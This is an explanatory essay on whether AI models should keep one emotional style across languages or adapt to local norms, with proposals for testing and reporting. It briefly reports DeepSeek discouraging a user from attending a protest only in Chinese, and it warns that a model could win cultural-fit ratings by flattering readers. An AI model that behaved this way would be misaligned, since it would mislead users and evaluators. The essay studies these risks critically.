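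The models mostly expressed the same liberal, secular values in every language. They disagreed strongly that a son's education matters more than a daughter's. When a woman wrote that her husband had hit her, they told her in every language that it was not her fault. The models sometimes declined to say whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else, but when they answered, they usually agreed strongly. Only 12% of people in the human survey agreed strongly. This gap is a large error by the distributional standard, but Piper thinks the models got such questions right.

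She tested what the models recommended but did not measure how warmly they worded it. Anthropic measured warmth in conversations in 20 languages and found that Claude's replies were warmer in Hindi and Arabic than in English and Russian. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can keep the same stated values across languages while its tone changes. But they tested different versions of Claude, so nobody has yet shown both the stable values and the changing tone in one model.

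The opposite can also happen. When a user planned to attend a protest despite a worried sister's advice, DeepSeek explained how to reassure the sister in both English and Chinese, but it reliably tried to talk the user out of going only in Chinese. Someone who compared only the tone of the replies could easily have missed this difference, so tone and stated values need separate tests.

Piper's test is too small to rule out modest differences. If a model gave an unusual answer 30% of the time in one language, the chance of missing it in all three attempts would be 0.7³, or about 34%. The open-ended questions produced more variation than the agree-or-disagree ones. ChatGPT listed good manners and hard work among the most important qualities for children when asked in Chinese, and tolerance and perseverance when asked in English. But DeepSeek consistently put tolerance first in Chinese, which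 counts against Chinese culture as the explanation. Piper concludes that people should be slow to attribute random variation to culture, and the same caution applies to tone.

She also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in English before translating its answer. If that is common, it could help explain why the values stayed constant, though the tone could still change in translation.

A better test would measure values and warmth in the same replies. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood presented 55 items from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet, both as survey questions and as realistic requests for advice, and compared the answers with data from 90 nations. Native speakers could score such advice separately for the values it expresses and for its warmth. The warmth scores would need their own human baseline, because the World Values Survey does not record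 how people give advice.

### The case for adapting to local norms

Adaptation is easiest to justify when getting the manner wrong has consequences, as when an Iranian passenger accepts a free taxi ride that the driver offered only out of politeness. In languages with honorifics, such as Korean, a model has to adapt because it must choose a level of politeness.

Adaptation is riskier when a model guesses users' preferences from their nationality. Suppose 60% of people in country A prefer reserve, 60% of people in country B prefer expressiveness, and each country supplies half of the users. A model that is expressive with everyone suits 50% of users. Choosing the tone by country raises that to 60%, but the other 40% now get the wrong tone because of their nationality.

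The emotional norms of people who have moved between cultures are especially hard to guess. Neither a Chinese surname nor an American address would reveal that Chinese Americans tend to value both excitement and calm highly. National averages also hide regional differences; people in Kerala and Karnataka, for example, judge smiles differently. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering models by broad attributes can stereotype people, and recommend testing attributes in combination. A developer would then check how a model addresses older women in rural Ghana, rather than testing its treatment of Ghanaians and of women separately.

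Local norms can also burden some people more than others. If a society expects women to smile more than men, an image generator that matches that society's photographs will reproduce the expectation. If an office expects junior women to hide their anger, a chatbot that adapts to local norms will help a woman write a milder complaint than it would help her male colleague write. Piper would not train a sexist AI to cater to people with sexist views, though she would leave them free to train their own. Her argument concerns stated values, but a display rule that applies only to women is hard to separate from a view about women.

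Sorensen and colleagues recognize a similar drawback in distributional pluralism, which reproduces common answers even when they are harmful. They suggest ruling out unreasonable answers first. That helps in clear cases, but somebody has to decide which display rules are unreasonable, and that decision may bring back the developer's own norms. For a complaint to a manager, a less drastic solution is for the chatbot to offer a softened draft and a direct one, explain how a local manager might receive each, and let the woman choose. Overton pluralism works well here because she has asked for something to send and can compare two versions.

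A model can also impose a burden that isn't part of the local custom, as GPT-4o did when it applied its own rules about gender to taarof.

### The case for one consistent character

Piper likes the idea of everyone interacting in "a single shared reality" instead of separate bubbles. If a model told people different things depending on their language, they could not compare its answers or rely on it equally. Similarly, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's character to stay stable because predictable behaviour is safer.

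Warmth can conflict with this aim when it displaces criticism. In the example of the business plan, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker might form different ideas of how good the plan is. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and they say that selective emphasis can create a false impression. Extra praise in one language would breach that standard if it misled the reader, even if each sentence was true.

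But a model can convey the same judgment everywhere without using the same manner. Researchers could show the Hindi feedback to Hindi speakers and the Russian feedback to Russian speakers, then ask each group how good the plan is according to the feedback, on a scale from 1 to 10. If both groups answered 5 on average, the warmer wording would have left the verdict intact, whereas an average of 8 from the Hindi speakers would mean the adaptation had changed it. Both groups would need instructions to set aside their own opinions of the plan, since those might differ.

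Using the same emotional style in every language would not be neutral. Piper herself says that no AI is unbiased. "I've got you" is comforting in English but tiresome in Chinese, so a model that always translated it faithfully would affect the two groups of users differently. The argument for consistency is therefore strong for facts, advice and honesty, but weak for emotional style, such as the use of exclamation marks.

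### Letting users choose

Users can already adjust some of a model's emotional expression. OpenAI lets them select a base style for ChatGPT and separately tune characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. A user in Toronto who writes in Korean but prefers American enthusiasm can ask for it, as can anyone whose preferences differ from local norms. Letting users choose serves minorities and emigrants better than any rule based on nationality, and the developer does not need to know anything about them.

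The main weakness of a warmth setting is that people who never open the settings menu still get the default. The setting also changes only the amount of warmth, so it cannot make a model refuse the first offer of coffee and accept a later one, or let a user change where a reply puts its praise. "Less warm" may not mean the same thing in Arabic as in English, and a developer would have to test whether it does.

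A user's choice also affects other people. A colleague may find an enthusiastic email odd, and a picture of grinning Polish grandmothers may please the person who requested it while misrepresenting the women it depicts. For text addressed to someone else, the recipient and the occasion should count for more than the user's own taste. For pictures of a population, the best guide is photographs of that population on similar occasions.

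For ordinary conversation, the most defensible policy is probably for a model to keep the substance of its replies the same for everyone, follow any stated preference, and otherwise take cues from how the person writes. Nationality is a last resort, for customs such as honorifics where the model needs some starting point. With this policy, people who write stiffly in a second language may get stiff replies they do not want, but they can ask for a different tone.

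### What a developer would have to publish

A claim of pluralism in emotional expression should begin by naming the form it refers to, because each form needs different evidence.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The model offers a range of expressions (Overton) | Which expressions local judges consider reasonable in each situation, and how many of them the model's options include |
| The model adapts when asked (steerable) | Ratings by members of the group, who do not know which replies came from the model, and a measure of how much the replies for that group vary |
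| The model reflects a population (distributional) | A named population, matching human data, and the full spread of both sets of results with margins of error |

To support any of these claims, the developer would also have to give the model's version, the date, the languages, the settings and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Without these details, nobody could tell whether the results still applied after an update like those of January and February 2026.

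Developers should report results separately for each group. Sorensen and colleagues call one model a Pareto improvement on another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose an update raises the share of Brazilian users who find the tone suitable from 70% to 80% but lowers the Japanese share from 70% to 62%. With equal numbers of users, the average rises from 70% to 71%, but the update is not a Pareto improvement. A developer that published only the average would conceal the decline among Japanese users.

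Testing combinations of attributes quickly becomes expensive. Five countries, two genders, three age groups and three relationships between writer and reader make 90 combinations. At 100 replies each, the developer needs 9,000 replies from the model and 9,000 from people, with most of the cost in collecting the human replies. Even then, the margin of error for each combination would be as much as 10 points. A developer could reasonably begin with a few situations where mistakes matter, such as condolences, refusals and criticism of someone's work, and limit its claim to those.

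When a model gives criticism, evaluators also need to compare what readers in each language understand the verdict to be. Otherwise a model could earn high ratings for cultural fit by telling people what they like to hear.

Developers already publish some related evidence. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced early results on how well models adhere to the spec, and Askell and Carlsmith promise to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from Anthropic's intentions, for example in the reports that accompany new models. *SpecEval* (2025) tests adherence from outside, using other models as judges. But a model exactly as warm as OpenAI intends may still be too warm for readers in Helsinki, and a judge model that cannot distinguish two Korean speech levels would miss mistakes in either.

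A claim that meets these requirements would be narrow. For example, a developer might report that in Korean customer-service chats in November 2026, a named model used a speech level that Korean raters accepted in 94% of replies, compared with 96% for human staff. That result would support a claim about honorifics in Korean customer service, but the developer would need another study to support a claim about condolences.
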